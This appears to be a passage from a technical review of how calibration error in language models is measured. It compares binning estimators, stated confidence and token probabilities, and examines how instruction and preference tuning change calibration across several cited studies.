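Cancellation lowers ECE and chance variation raises it, so a published value can be too low or too high. Using more questions reduces chance variation but not cancellation.

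The score also depends on which bin includes a value on a boundary, such as 0.9 when there are ten bins of equal width. Kim and Kang put boundary values in the upper bin, so an answer at 0.90 shares a bin with answers at 0.95 and 1.00. Putting boundary values in the lower bin would separate the two halves of the example above and raise the score from zero to 0.04. Readers can't tell which rule a paper used if it specifies only "ten equal-width bins".

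SmoothECE, a method by Błasiok and Nakkiran, avoids fixed bins. As Kim and Kang describe it, SmoothECE smooths both the accuracy curve and the distribution of confidence with a bell-shaped weighting. At each confidence level, nearby answers count most and distant ones very little, so changing an answer's confidence from 0.899 to 0.901 barely changes the score. Overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel if they occur at confidence levels that are close together relative to the width of the weighting. This width corresponds to the bin width, and the original method includes a rule for setting it.

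### Which estimator comes closest

To judge an estimator, researchers need to know the true calibration error, which real data can't provide. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) therefore used simulated data in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted two smooth curves to the outputs of each of ten image classifiers, one for the distribution of confidence and one for the calibration curve. They could then calculate the true error from the curves, draw artificial test sets of any size, and measure how far each estimator was off on average.

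They compared four main approaches:

- **Equal-width bins** have noisy accuracies at the low end, because image classifiers give most answers very high confidence and few answers fall there.
- **Equal-mass bins** each hold the same number of answers. This gave less bias than equal width in every comparison on realistic data.
- The **debiased** estimator works out how much of each bin's gap chance would produce and subtracts it.
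- The **monotone sweep** starts with two bins and keeps adding more. It stops before accuracy fails to rise from one bin to the next, on the grounds that any such dip is probably noise.

On realistic data, the sweep with equal-mass bins did best. Its average bias, ignoring sign, was about 30% smaller than the debiased estimator's with the same bins. On perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator did better than the sweep. The best choice therefore depends on how miscalibrated the model is, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. Roelofs and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since both methods did better than the usual equal-width bins.

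Their results on sample size are more sobering. In a separate simulation with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, they asked how often a test would detect real miscalibration while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time. Detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 answers, even with the sweep. With fewer than 500 answers, the error had to be above 0.10 for reliable detection. (These figures refer to the root of the mean squared gap, which is never smaller than the average gap that ordinary ECE measures.)

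The sweep may suit language models less well because it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption by the behaviour of models trained by maximum likelihood, which is how base models learn to predict text. Their argument doesn't cover confidence numbers that a model writes out after preference training. Such a model could have a real dip in accuracy between a stated 90% and a stated 95%, and the sweep would treat it as noise.

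### Round numbers in stated confidence

Stated confidence is a special case because models use so few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for an answer and an integer confidence from 0 to 100 on three datasets, MMLU (multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that test common misconceptions). Each model's three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, while GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. No model used more than 30 of the 101 possible values on any dataset.

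The claim that three values cover over 78% of answers holds for averages across the three datasets, but on single datasets the share ranges from 76.5% to 93.4%. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since GPT-5.2's shares on the three datasets average 83.5% but the summary table gives 85.3%. It is safe to say that the three values cover more than three quarters of answers.

On the standard scale, between 89% and 97% of the values each model gave were multiples of five. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to 0–73, the share was still above 70% for every model, so convenient fractions of the range don't fully explain the pattern.

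Bunching of this kind lowers the floor but makes it harder to choose bins. If 40% of the answers have a stated confidence of 95, four of ten equal-mass bins may contain only 95s, with the answers divided among them arbitrarily. The accuracies of those bins differ only by chance, so splitting the group doubles its floor without adding any information about calibration. Equal-width bins have the boundary problem at 90 and can mix 90, 95 and 100 in one bin.

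Dai and Wang calculated ECE with different bins from the same MMLU answers and confidence values for each model. GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-mass bins, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.115 and 0.078. According to their table, going from ten to twenty equal-width bins raised GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.102, although their text describes a change of only about 13%.

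A simple alternative is to use one bin for each confidence value the model gives. Overconfidence at one value then can't cancel underconfidence at another within the same bin, and the common values have enough answers for a precise estimate. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 40.8% of the 1,000 MMLU questions and was right on 89% of those. A calibrated model would show a gap of about 0.009 by chance on a group that size, so the observed gap of 0.06 is very unlikely to be luck. Comparing accuracy at 95 before and after fine-tuning would also show whether a rating of 95 still meant the same accuracy. Values the model rarely gives would still need pooling.

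Changing the confidence scale affected the score as much as changing the bins did. When Dai and Wang switched to asking for a number from 0 to 20, GPT-5.2's average ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05, while accuracy stayed about the same. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore needs to use the same scale both times.

All of these effects are modest compared with some others. Kim and Kang measured the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token-probability confidence for 20 combinations of model and dataset, each with roughly 700 to 1,200 questions. When token probabilities were read after a bare question, replacing ten-bin ECE with one of three other estimators, including a variant of SmoothECE, changed that difference by 0.005 to 0.027 on average. The largest change in any single combination was 0.092. Some of the estimator's influence cancels out when one ECE is subtracted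 from another, which may be why these averages are smaller than the shifts in Dai and Wang's individual scores. On a test of 1,000 questions, the choice of estimator could easily account for a rise of 0.02 in ECE after fine-tuning, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.05 to 0.15.

### Rating the chosen answer or every option

Which answers the model rates can affect the score far more than the bins do. On a question with four options, a researcher can ask for the model's confidence in only the option it chose or in each option in turn. If the model rates only its chosen answers, the base rate of right answers equals its accuracy. If it rates all four options, the base rate is 25% for every model, because only one option is right.

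A model that picks the right option 70% of the time and states 90% confidence in every option it rates has an ECE of 0.20 on its chosen answers and 0.65 on all options.

Token probabilities behave differently because, after rescaling, the probabilities of the four options sum to 1. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to its chosen option and 0.033 to each of the other three. If the chosen option is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the model is overconfident by 0.20 on the chosen option and underconfident by 0.067 on each of the others. The average gap across the four options is 0.10.

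| ECE at 70% accuracy | Chosen answer only | All four options |
|---|---|---|
| States 90% for every answer it rates | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Token probability of 0.90 for the chosen option, rest split equally | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Rating all four options more than triples the first score and halves the second. The scores for stated confidence and token probabilities then differ widely, even though the two are equally overconfident about the answers the model gives.

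Two papers from 2026 show how the choice of rated answers can change the score. Both measured the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, using ten equal-width bins. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) had the model rate only its chosen answer and got an ECE of 0.237. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) had it rate all four options and got 0.513. The model's accuracy was nearly the same in both papers, at 68.4% and 69.1%, so it doesn't explain the gap in ECE.

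The base rate can account for a difference of this size. In the results of Proskurina and colleagues, mean stated confidence was 91.8% and accuracy was 68.4%. The gap of 0.234 is almost the whole ECE. Only one in four options is correct, so if the model had stated 91.8% for all four, its ECE would have been 0.668. The actual score was 0.513, so its mean confidence over the four options was at most 76%. The model did lower its confidence for some options, but not nearly enough to match the 25% that were correct.

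The gap of 0.276 between the two papers doesn't isolate the effect of which answers were rated, because the prompts also differed. Proskurina and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage and used the chat template. Without the template, the latter group's score was 0.649. A better comparison would have the model rate all four options in a single run, then compute ECE once on all the ratings and once on those for the chosen options alone.

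Someone who reads a chatbot's answer sees only the option it chose, so the chosen-answer score describes what that person can rely on. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues wanted to know whether a model also gives low confidence to answers that deserve it, which matters when the model checks answers from elsewhere. Their scheme also helps when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because 25% of the rated answers are correct however much the model's accuracy changes. Higher accuracy therefore can't lower the ECE of stated confidence simply by making more of the rated answers correct.

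The drawback of scoring all four options is that the three rejected ones make up three quarters of the score. Suppose a model states 70% for its chosen option and 10% for each of the others, and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is then zero whether all options are scored or only the chosen one. If fine-tuning raises its stated confidence in each rejected option to 50% and changes nothing else, the all-option ECE rises to 0.30, while the chosen-option ECE stays at zero.

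## Instruction tuning at equal accuracy: token probability against stated confidence

In 2023, OpenAI published two reliability diagrams for GPT-4, one for the base model and one for the model after instruction and preference training. Both diagrams used the same subset of MMLU and plotted the token probabilities of all four options for each question, so a quarter of the plotted answers were correct in each diagram. The base model was well calibrated, and the tuned model was clearly worse. A difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain this, because the two models did about equally well on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of professional and academic exams.

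Tian and colleagues found a similar decline in the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities after RLHF. They then tested whether chat models are better calibrated when they state their confidence. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia questions, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. Confidence stated along with a single guess had a lower ECE than the model's estimated answer probability in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for four guesses with probabilities raised the count to 14. Later papers often cite this work for the claim that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability in chat models.

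The 15 comparisons did not use token probabilities, though. Many companies don't release them, so Tian and colleagues used agreement among ten samples instead. The result also depended on the prompt. On the science questions, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.256 with sampling agreement and 0.234 when it stated its confidence along with the answer, but 0.340 when it answered first and stated its confidence in a second round. For Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, stated confidence halved the ECE, from 0.151 to 0.071, while the Brier score got worse, going from 0.156 to 0.186. (Those Brier scores are for confidence values that the researchers had already rescaled to fit the data better.)

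A bigger limitation is that the study compares token probability with stated confidence only in chat models. It has no stated confidence from base models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made stated confidence better or worse. That requires both measures from the base and chat versions of the same model.

### Both readings before and after tuning

Proskurina and colleagues measured both token probability and stated confidence in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They first computed the model's probability for each option, rescaled these to sum to 1, and took the most probable option as the model's answer. In a second pass, they showed the model the question and that answer and asked for the probability, between 0 and 1,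 that it was correct, so both measures apply to the same answer. Every reply contained a usable number, so they excluded no questions.

In four of the nine comparisons, the change in accuracy was not statistically significant:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
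| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6% → 81.6% | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.353 → 0.228 |

The ECE of token probability rose in all four equal-accuracy comparisons and in the five where accuracy changed. On MMLU it rose by 0.169 for Qwen and 0.211 for Mistral while accuracy moved by a tenth of a percentage point, so the confidence values must have changed. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so base Mistral's mean token confidence was between 58.4% and 60.8%. After tuning, it could have been as high as 82.0%.

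Proskurina and colleagues also measured how evenly each model spreads its probability over the options, using entropy scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means an equal split. Mistral's average on MMLU fell from 0.680 to 0.328. For comparison, a model that puts 70% on one of four options and 10% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.68, and one that puts 90% on one option and splits the rest evenly has 0.31. Qwen's average on MMLU fell from 0.430 to 0.131. Llama's average on ARC-Easy fell only from 0.188 to 0.173, and its token-probability ECE also barely changed.

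We would expect this pattern if preference training concentrates probability on favoured answers, but these pairs don't separate preference training from supervised instruction tuning.

Two versions with equal accuracy may still be right on different questions, but there is some evidence that this matters little here. On CommonsenseQA, the two versions of Qwen chose the same option on at least 1,104 of 1,200 questions, yet the ECE of token probability rose from 0.016 to 0.127. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, which would explain about 0.03 of that rise.

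The results do not support the 2023 ranking for these models. Stated confidence never had a lower ECE than token probability, before or after tuning, though the two tied for tuned Llama on ARC-Easy. Tuning narrowed the difference in eight of the nine comparisons, but sometimes because token probability became less well calibrated. That explains almost all of the drop from 0.354 to 0.131 for Mistral on MMLU. These models are much smaller than GPT-4, and the prompt asks for confidence after the answer, as in the two-round format that did badly with GPT-3.5. The 2023 ranking may well hold for the models and prompts it covered, but it does not hold for chat models in general.

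### Why the same rise in stated confidence helps on one benchmark and hurts on another

Tuning raised mean stated confidence in all nine comparisons. Its ECE fell in six of them and rose in three. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how this can happen:

| Benchmark and version | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Absolute difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 0.330 | 0.330 |
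| ARC-Easy, tuned | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| MMLU, base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.159 | 0.166 |
| MMLU, tuned | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.234 | 0.237 |
| CommonsenseQA, base | 70.8% | 46.8% | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| CommonsenseQA, tuned | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.152 | 0.159 |

In every row, ECE is within 0.01 of the difference between mean stated confidence and accuracy. The base model's mean stated confidence is about 48% on every benchmark, and the tuned model's is about 91%. If accuracy is the same before and after tuning, the tuned model has the lower ECE whenever that accuracy is above roughly 70%, the midpoint between the two means. Accuracy is well above 70% on ARC-Easy and below it on MMLU.

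Tuning shifted stated confidence by more than 40 points on both benchmarks, but calibration error fell by three quarters on ARC-Easy and rose by about 40% on MMLU. The error on MMLU rose even though accuracy improved by four points, which on its own lowered the tuned model's ECE. A team that tested on only one of these benchmarks could therefore conclude that tuning improved calibration or that it made it worse, depending on which one they chose.

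The tuned model's mean confidence was highest on MMLU, the benchmark where its accuracy was lowest. This may be because reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct, as earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Training against such a reward would raise stated confidence on easy and hard questions alike. The averages don't show whether the model still gives its right answers slightly higher confidence than its wrong ones within a benchmark, but AUROC would.

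### Qwen's errors in both directions

Qwen2.5-7B does not fit this account on MMLU. The base model's mean stated confidence was 59.8% and its accuracy was 71.8%, a difference of 0.120, but its ECE was 0.408. After tuning, the difference was 0.030 and the ECE was 0.298. Confidence must have been too high in some bins and too low in others, so the errors cancelled in the averages.

The published figures are enough to work out how much of each there was. Let O be the overconfident part of ECE, the weighted gaps from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and let U be the underconfident part. Then:

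O + U = ECE

O − U = mean confidence − accuracy

Adding the two equations and halving gives O, and subtracting them and halving gives U. For the four comparisons at nearly equal accuracy, the stated-confidence results split like this:

| Model and benchmark | Overconfident part | Underconfident part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.26 → 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.06 → 0.02 |
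| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.33 → 0.22 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from less underconfidence. Qwen's overconfidence on MMLU was about as large after tuning as before. Mistral's ECE fell slightly even though its mean stated confidence rose from 84.9% to 91.5%, further from its accuracy of about 60%, because the underconfident part of the error shrank by more than the overconfident part grew. Someone worried about users trusting wrong answers would want to see overconfidence separately.

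A model that is right 72% of the time and states 60% confidence on average can have an ECE above 0.4. For example, it might state 95% for 60% of its answers and 5% for the other 40%, and be right 72% of the time in both groups. Its mean confidence would then be 59% and its ECE 0.406, almost exactly the base model's scores. Other patterns could give the same scores, but any of them must include both large overconfidence and large underconfidence.

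The base model's stated confidence may be a poor baseline. A base model hasn't been trained to rate its own answers, and Proskurina and colleagues constrained the output to a number, so they would have got one even if it was meaningless. A fall in ECE after tuning may show only that the tuned model follows the instruction better. This is less of a problem for the token-probability comparison, because base models are already trained to predict likely continuations.

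Stated confidence comes out worse in studies where the model rates all four options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six pairs of base and tuned models, and tuning raised the ECE of stated confidence on MMLU in every pair, even without the chat template. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.348 to 0.649. Only a quarter of the rated answers are correct, so there is little underconfidence for a general rise in stated confidence to correct.

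Their token-probability results agree with Proskurina and colleagues'. ECE rose in all six pairs with the same plain prompt before and after tuning. For Qwen3-30B, it rose from 0.040 to 0.113, while accuracy went from 81.4% to 82.1%.

### How closely the two readings move together

If a model's stated confidence reflected its token probability, the two would rise and fall together across questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested this on 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. They compared the score with the chosen option's share of the total probability across all options. Within each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1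 a perfect one.

Averaging makes the link look much stronger. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each reading for every combination, the correlation between the averages was 0.483. But tuned models are higher than base models on both readings, so pooling the two groups creates a correlation even if neither group has one. The correlation was 0.261 among base models and −0.005 among tuned models.

Bunching near the top of the scale is part of the reason for the weak link. If a model states 9 out of 10 for every answer, stated confidence has no variation and can't correlate with anything. Bunched token probabilities have a similar effect, which a simple model makes clear. Let stated confidence equal token probability plus random noise that is unrelated to it. If the token probabilities have standard deviation σ and the noise has standard deviation τ, the correlation is:

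r = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

With σ = 0.20 and τ = 0.10, r is 0.89. If tuning pushes the token probabilities towards 1, so that σ falls to 0.02, and the noise stays the same, r drops to 0.20. Stated confidence is still within about ten points of token probability, but the correlation is lower because token probability now varies so little between questions. A low correlation in a tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the two readings have diverged.

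The data broadly fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that larger tuned models often have token probabilities near 1, and that small base models often state a confidence of 8 or 10. In their regressions, a wider spread of stated confidence went with a higher correlation between stated confidence and token probability, but also with a larger distance between them, so spreading the stated values out does not by itself make them accurate. Correlation doesn't measure calibration, since halving every stated value would leave both the correlation and AUROC unchanged.

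Other findings are harder to explain by bunching. Zhang and colleagues preceded the question with criticism, praise or an irrelevant remark, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. All three raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with token probability. Stated confidence can evidently change for reasons unrelated to the question.

They also compared calibration before and after tuning. Averaged over many models, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.287 for tuned models and 0.191 for base models, a highly significant difference. But the prompts differed too, so the gap may not be due to tuning alone. The base models' prompts contained two worked examples with confidence scores of 5 and 6, or 4 and 5 in another version. The tuned models got instructions in the system prompt, with a score of 2 as the format example. The paper reports that very high scores in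 the examples push a model's own scores up, so the middling scores in the base models' examples may well have held theirs down.

Stating middling confidence can lower ECE on these tasks. Some are two-way choices, where a model that guesses and states a confidence of 5 out of 10 gets an ECE near zero. The examples may therefore partly explain the base models' lower ECE, and the comparison doesn't hold accuracy equal either. The smaller study by Proskurina and colleagues is better evidence about what tuning did because it used one prompt for both versions.

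### An intent-classification test where token calibration improved

The clearest exception to the token-probability results comes from Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. Intent classification means assigning a request to a category, as when a voice assistant has to recognise "Set an alarm for 7am" as a request to set an alarm. They tested 41 models and measured calibration on 500 requests with 60 possible labels. Among eight base and tuned pairs, ECE was higher after tuning in five and lower in three:

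| Pair | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% → 62.4% | 0.173 → 0.066 | 0.153 → 0.160 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.2% → 65.0% | 0.220 → 0.085 | 0.228 → 0.212 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% → 64.2% | 0.396 → 0.329 | 0.316 → 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 65.0% → 62.2% | 0.171 → 0.249 | 0.188 → 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.6% → 58.0% | 0.098 → 0.207 | 0.189 → 0.259 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.4% → 43.8% | 0.380 → 0.448 | 0.324 → 0.370 |
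| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.4% → 34.2% | 0.074 → 0.124 | 0.148 → 0.155 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% → 29.6% | 0.157 → 0.179 | 0.153 → 0.218 |

Qwen2.5-7B is the striking case, because tuning raised the same model's token-probability ECE on all three of Proskurina and colleagues' benchmarks.

The tuned model's ECE was lower even though its accuracy fell by seven points. The effect of that drop on ECE depends on whether the base model was overconfident or underconfident, which the published scores don't show. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was 86.7%, and tuning must have lowered it to 69.0% or less. If it was underconfident throughout, its mean confidence was 52.1%, and the drop in accuracy alone would have reduced ECE to about 0.10, accounting for roughly two thirds of the improvement.

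The Brier score got slightly worse, but it also depends on accuracy. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would have scored 0.212 before tuning and 0.235 after. The base model scored 0.059 better than that and the tuned model 0.075 better, so the confidence values may have become a little more useful even though the answers got worse. Qwen2.5-3B is a clearer example of improvement, since its accuracy rose by less than three points while its ECE fell by 0.135 and its Brier score also improved.

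The answer format is a more promising explanation. Proskurina and colleagues rescaled the probabilities over a few fixed options, while Ganesh and colleagues let the model write its answer freely and used the probability of the whole string as its confidence. With free writing, the probability of one label can be split across several strings. A base model might put 0.55 on "alarm set" and 0.25 on "alarm_set", which adds up to 0.80 for the same intent. A tuned model that follows the prompt's instruction to use spaces might put 0.78 on the first string and 0.02 on the second. If both models are right 80% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.25 to 0.02, even though the intent's total probability is still 0.80.

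Format can affect accuracy too. Ganesh and colleagues counted invalid outputs as wrong and did not report how many each model produced, so some of Qwen's lost accuracy may be due to how it wrote the labels.

Sample size explains less. With 500 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model of similar accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 0.05 by chance, so the tuned Qwen2.5-7B's 0.066 is hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. But each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to produce a fall of 0.107. It could easily produce Llama-3.2-1B's rise of 0.022, which makes the count of five against three less certain than it looks.

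To test the format explanation, one could compute each model's probability for all 60 labels in a fixed spelling and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If Qwen's improvement disappears, it came from writing the labels more consistently. If it remains, tuning can improve token calibration on one task and damage it on another in the same model.

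## Agreement between repeated samples before and after preference training

When a model answers with a single token, sampling agreement at temperature 1 approaches the token's probability as the number of samples grows. If the letter A has a probability of 0.70, about 70% of the sampled answers will be A. With 50 samples, that share has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

Agreement between repeated samples differs from the probability of a single wording when several wordings share a meaning, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, because agreement combines their probabilities. Changing the sampling temperature also makes the two differ. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60:40 split becomes 69:31, so agreement rises even though the model hasn't changed.

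Agreement between samples and the token probability of the answer can differ even more when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose 30 of 50 written solutions to a problem end in 72 and the other 20 end in various wrong numbers. Agreement on 72 is 0.60. In any single solution, though, the working has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer's token probability may be 0.99. Agreement is lower because it also includes the uncertainty in the working.

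Agreement between repeated samples still reflects only one wording of the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning* that a model may answer paraphrases of the same question quite differently. When they drew six samples from six paraphrases instead of all six from the original, the uncertainty scores better separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Fifty answers grouped by meaning

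In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement between repeated samples to compare base and tuned models on open-ended questions. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each of up to 10,000 questions per dataset, they put five example questions with answers in the prompt and drew 50 samples at temperature 1. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The models answered in a short phrase, in a complete sentence or, for mathematics only, after written reasoning. In total, the researchers ran over 650 evaluations.

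The researchers then grouped the answers by meaning. For mathematics, they compared the final numbers or expressions, and for factual questions, they used a second language model to judge which answers meant the same. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 samples as the confidence in that answer. They measured calibration error using SmoothECE with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05.

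Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Many tuned models were overconfident. Writing out their reasoning on mathematics problems made base models underconfident. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

Some of the differences are large. On OpenMathInstruct, Qwen3-14B's base version had an error of 0.03 or less in both direct styles, while the tuned version had errors of 0.95 and 0.50. With written reasoning, the error fell from 0.20 in the base version to 0.15 in the tuned version.

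An overconfident model's error can't exceed one minus its accuracy, so the error of 0.95 means the tuned model's most common answer was right at most about 5% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues report that Qwen models often wrote out reasoning when the prompt asked for a single word, and they dropped such replies if the first line was longer than about 15 characters. The remaining replies may not represent how the model normally answers, so the 0.95 error is weak evidence about its confidence.

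They also plotted calibration error against accuracy for every model, with a line showing the ceiling, which is one minus accuracy. A model reaches this ceiling if it gives the same answer in all 50 samples for every question. Among base models that answered directly, error had no visible relation to accuracy. Among the overconfident configurations, error fell as accuracy rose, but hardly more than the ceiling did, so higher accuracy alone could explain most of the fall.

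The overall comparison between base and tuned models doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the tuned models received the examples through their chat templates with explicit formatting instructions, and most of them had gone through several kinds of tuning.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of why base models do so well rests on the idea that pretraining removes easily corrected errors in confidence, such as 70% confidence on questions where the model is right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome. If we count only whether the top answer is right, the loss in this case is:

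−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

With a confidence of 0.6, the loss would be 0.673. The model could make this correction by multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64 and rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower the loss. A more general version of the proof shows that a model close to meeting one of these conditions is also close to meeting the other.

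The idea that pretraining has already made the easy corrections is an assumption, and only a weaker statement of this kind has been proved. The argument for the assumption is that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point because accuracy is still improving, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

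How easy a correction is depends on whether the model can predict its own answer. The model produces one token at a time, so it has to start lowering the probability of "Paris" answers with the first token. In the example above, before rescaling, the probability of a first token that always leads to the top answer is multiplied by 0.64. The factor is 0.82 for a token that leads there half the time and 1 for a token that never does. The model therefore has to represent, before it writes anything, how likely each first token is to lead to its top answer, but it doesn't have to represent whether that answer is right.

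This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation, where the result depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each of the three answer styles (15 cases), they trained a LoRA version to predict the distribution of the original model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the LoRA version predicted this distribution well. Predictions were poor, and calibration was worse, in the cases with written reasoning and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

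The theory also requires test questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions make wrong answers frequent in the training text.

### How a reward sharpens the distribution

Supervised instruction tuning minimises the same cross-entropy loss, so the argument can extend to it. Reward training has a different optimum. Suppose a model can tell only that one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Giving the two answers 70% and 30% of the time yields an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while always giving the first yields 0.70. Reward is therefore highest at 100% agreement between samples, even though accuracy on such questions is 70%, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the answers are split 70:30.

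Preference training usually also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For two possible answers with rewards r₁ and r₂, the best solution under this objective is:

new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

With a 60:40 split and an exponent of 2, the odds are multiplied by e² and rise from 1.5 to 11.1, or about 92:8. This formula does not depend on which answer is true.

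The effect on calibration depends on which answers the reward favours. For example, a model might split its samples 60:40 between two answers on each question in a set, with the more common answer right 60% of the time. If the reward favours the more common answer on every question, perhaps because it sounds more natural, agreement rises to 92% while accuracy stays at 60%, so the calibration error rises from zero to 0.32.

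Sharpening harms calibration only when agreement rises faster than accuracy. If the reward always favours the true answer by the same amount, accuracy rises faster. The true answer's share of samples rises from 60% to 92% on 60% of the questions, and from 40% to 83% on the rest. The most common answer is now always right, but average agreement is 88%, so the model is underconfident.

DPO leads to the same formula without a separate reward model. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, set out its loss, which depends on how far training has changed the odds between a preferred and a rejected response. If people prefer the first response with probability q, the loss is lowest when:

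new odds = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, a consistent preference of 55 to 45 multiplies the odds by about e² ≈ 7.4, which matches the exponent of 2 used above. Even a preference this small can therefore turn 60:40 into 92:8. In practice, training stops before it reaches this optimum and one update affects many questions at once, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

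### Following the change through the training stages

The theory predicts that preference training harms calibration more than supervised tuning does. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with both instruction tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

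This is the cleanest comparison in the study by Nakkiran and colleagues, but it covers only one line of models and doesn't control for accuracy. The DPO version also had more training in total, and there was no version with the same amount of extra supervised training. Nakkiran and colleagues have also made their claim less specific. They wrote in the November 2025 abstract that reinforcement learning breaks calibration, but in the abstract of the later conference version they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general.

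Xie and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same examples in three ways: supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. On four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the chosen label's token probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the labels sum to 1. At temperature 1, agreement among valid answers would converge on this number as more samples were drawn. The table gives averages over the four tasks and the ceiling for an overconfident model.

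| | Accuracy | Ceiling (1 − accuracy) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 82.0% | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| Supervised tuning | 88.7% | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| GRPO | 85.5% | 0.145 | 0.139 |
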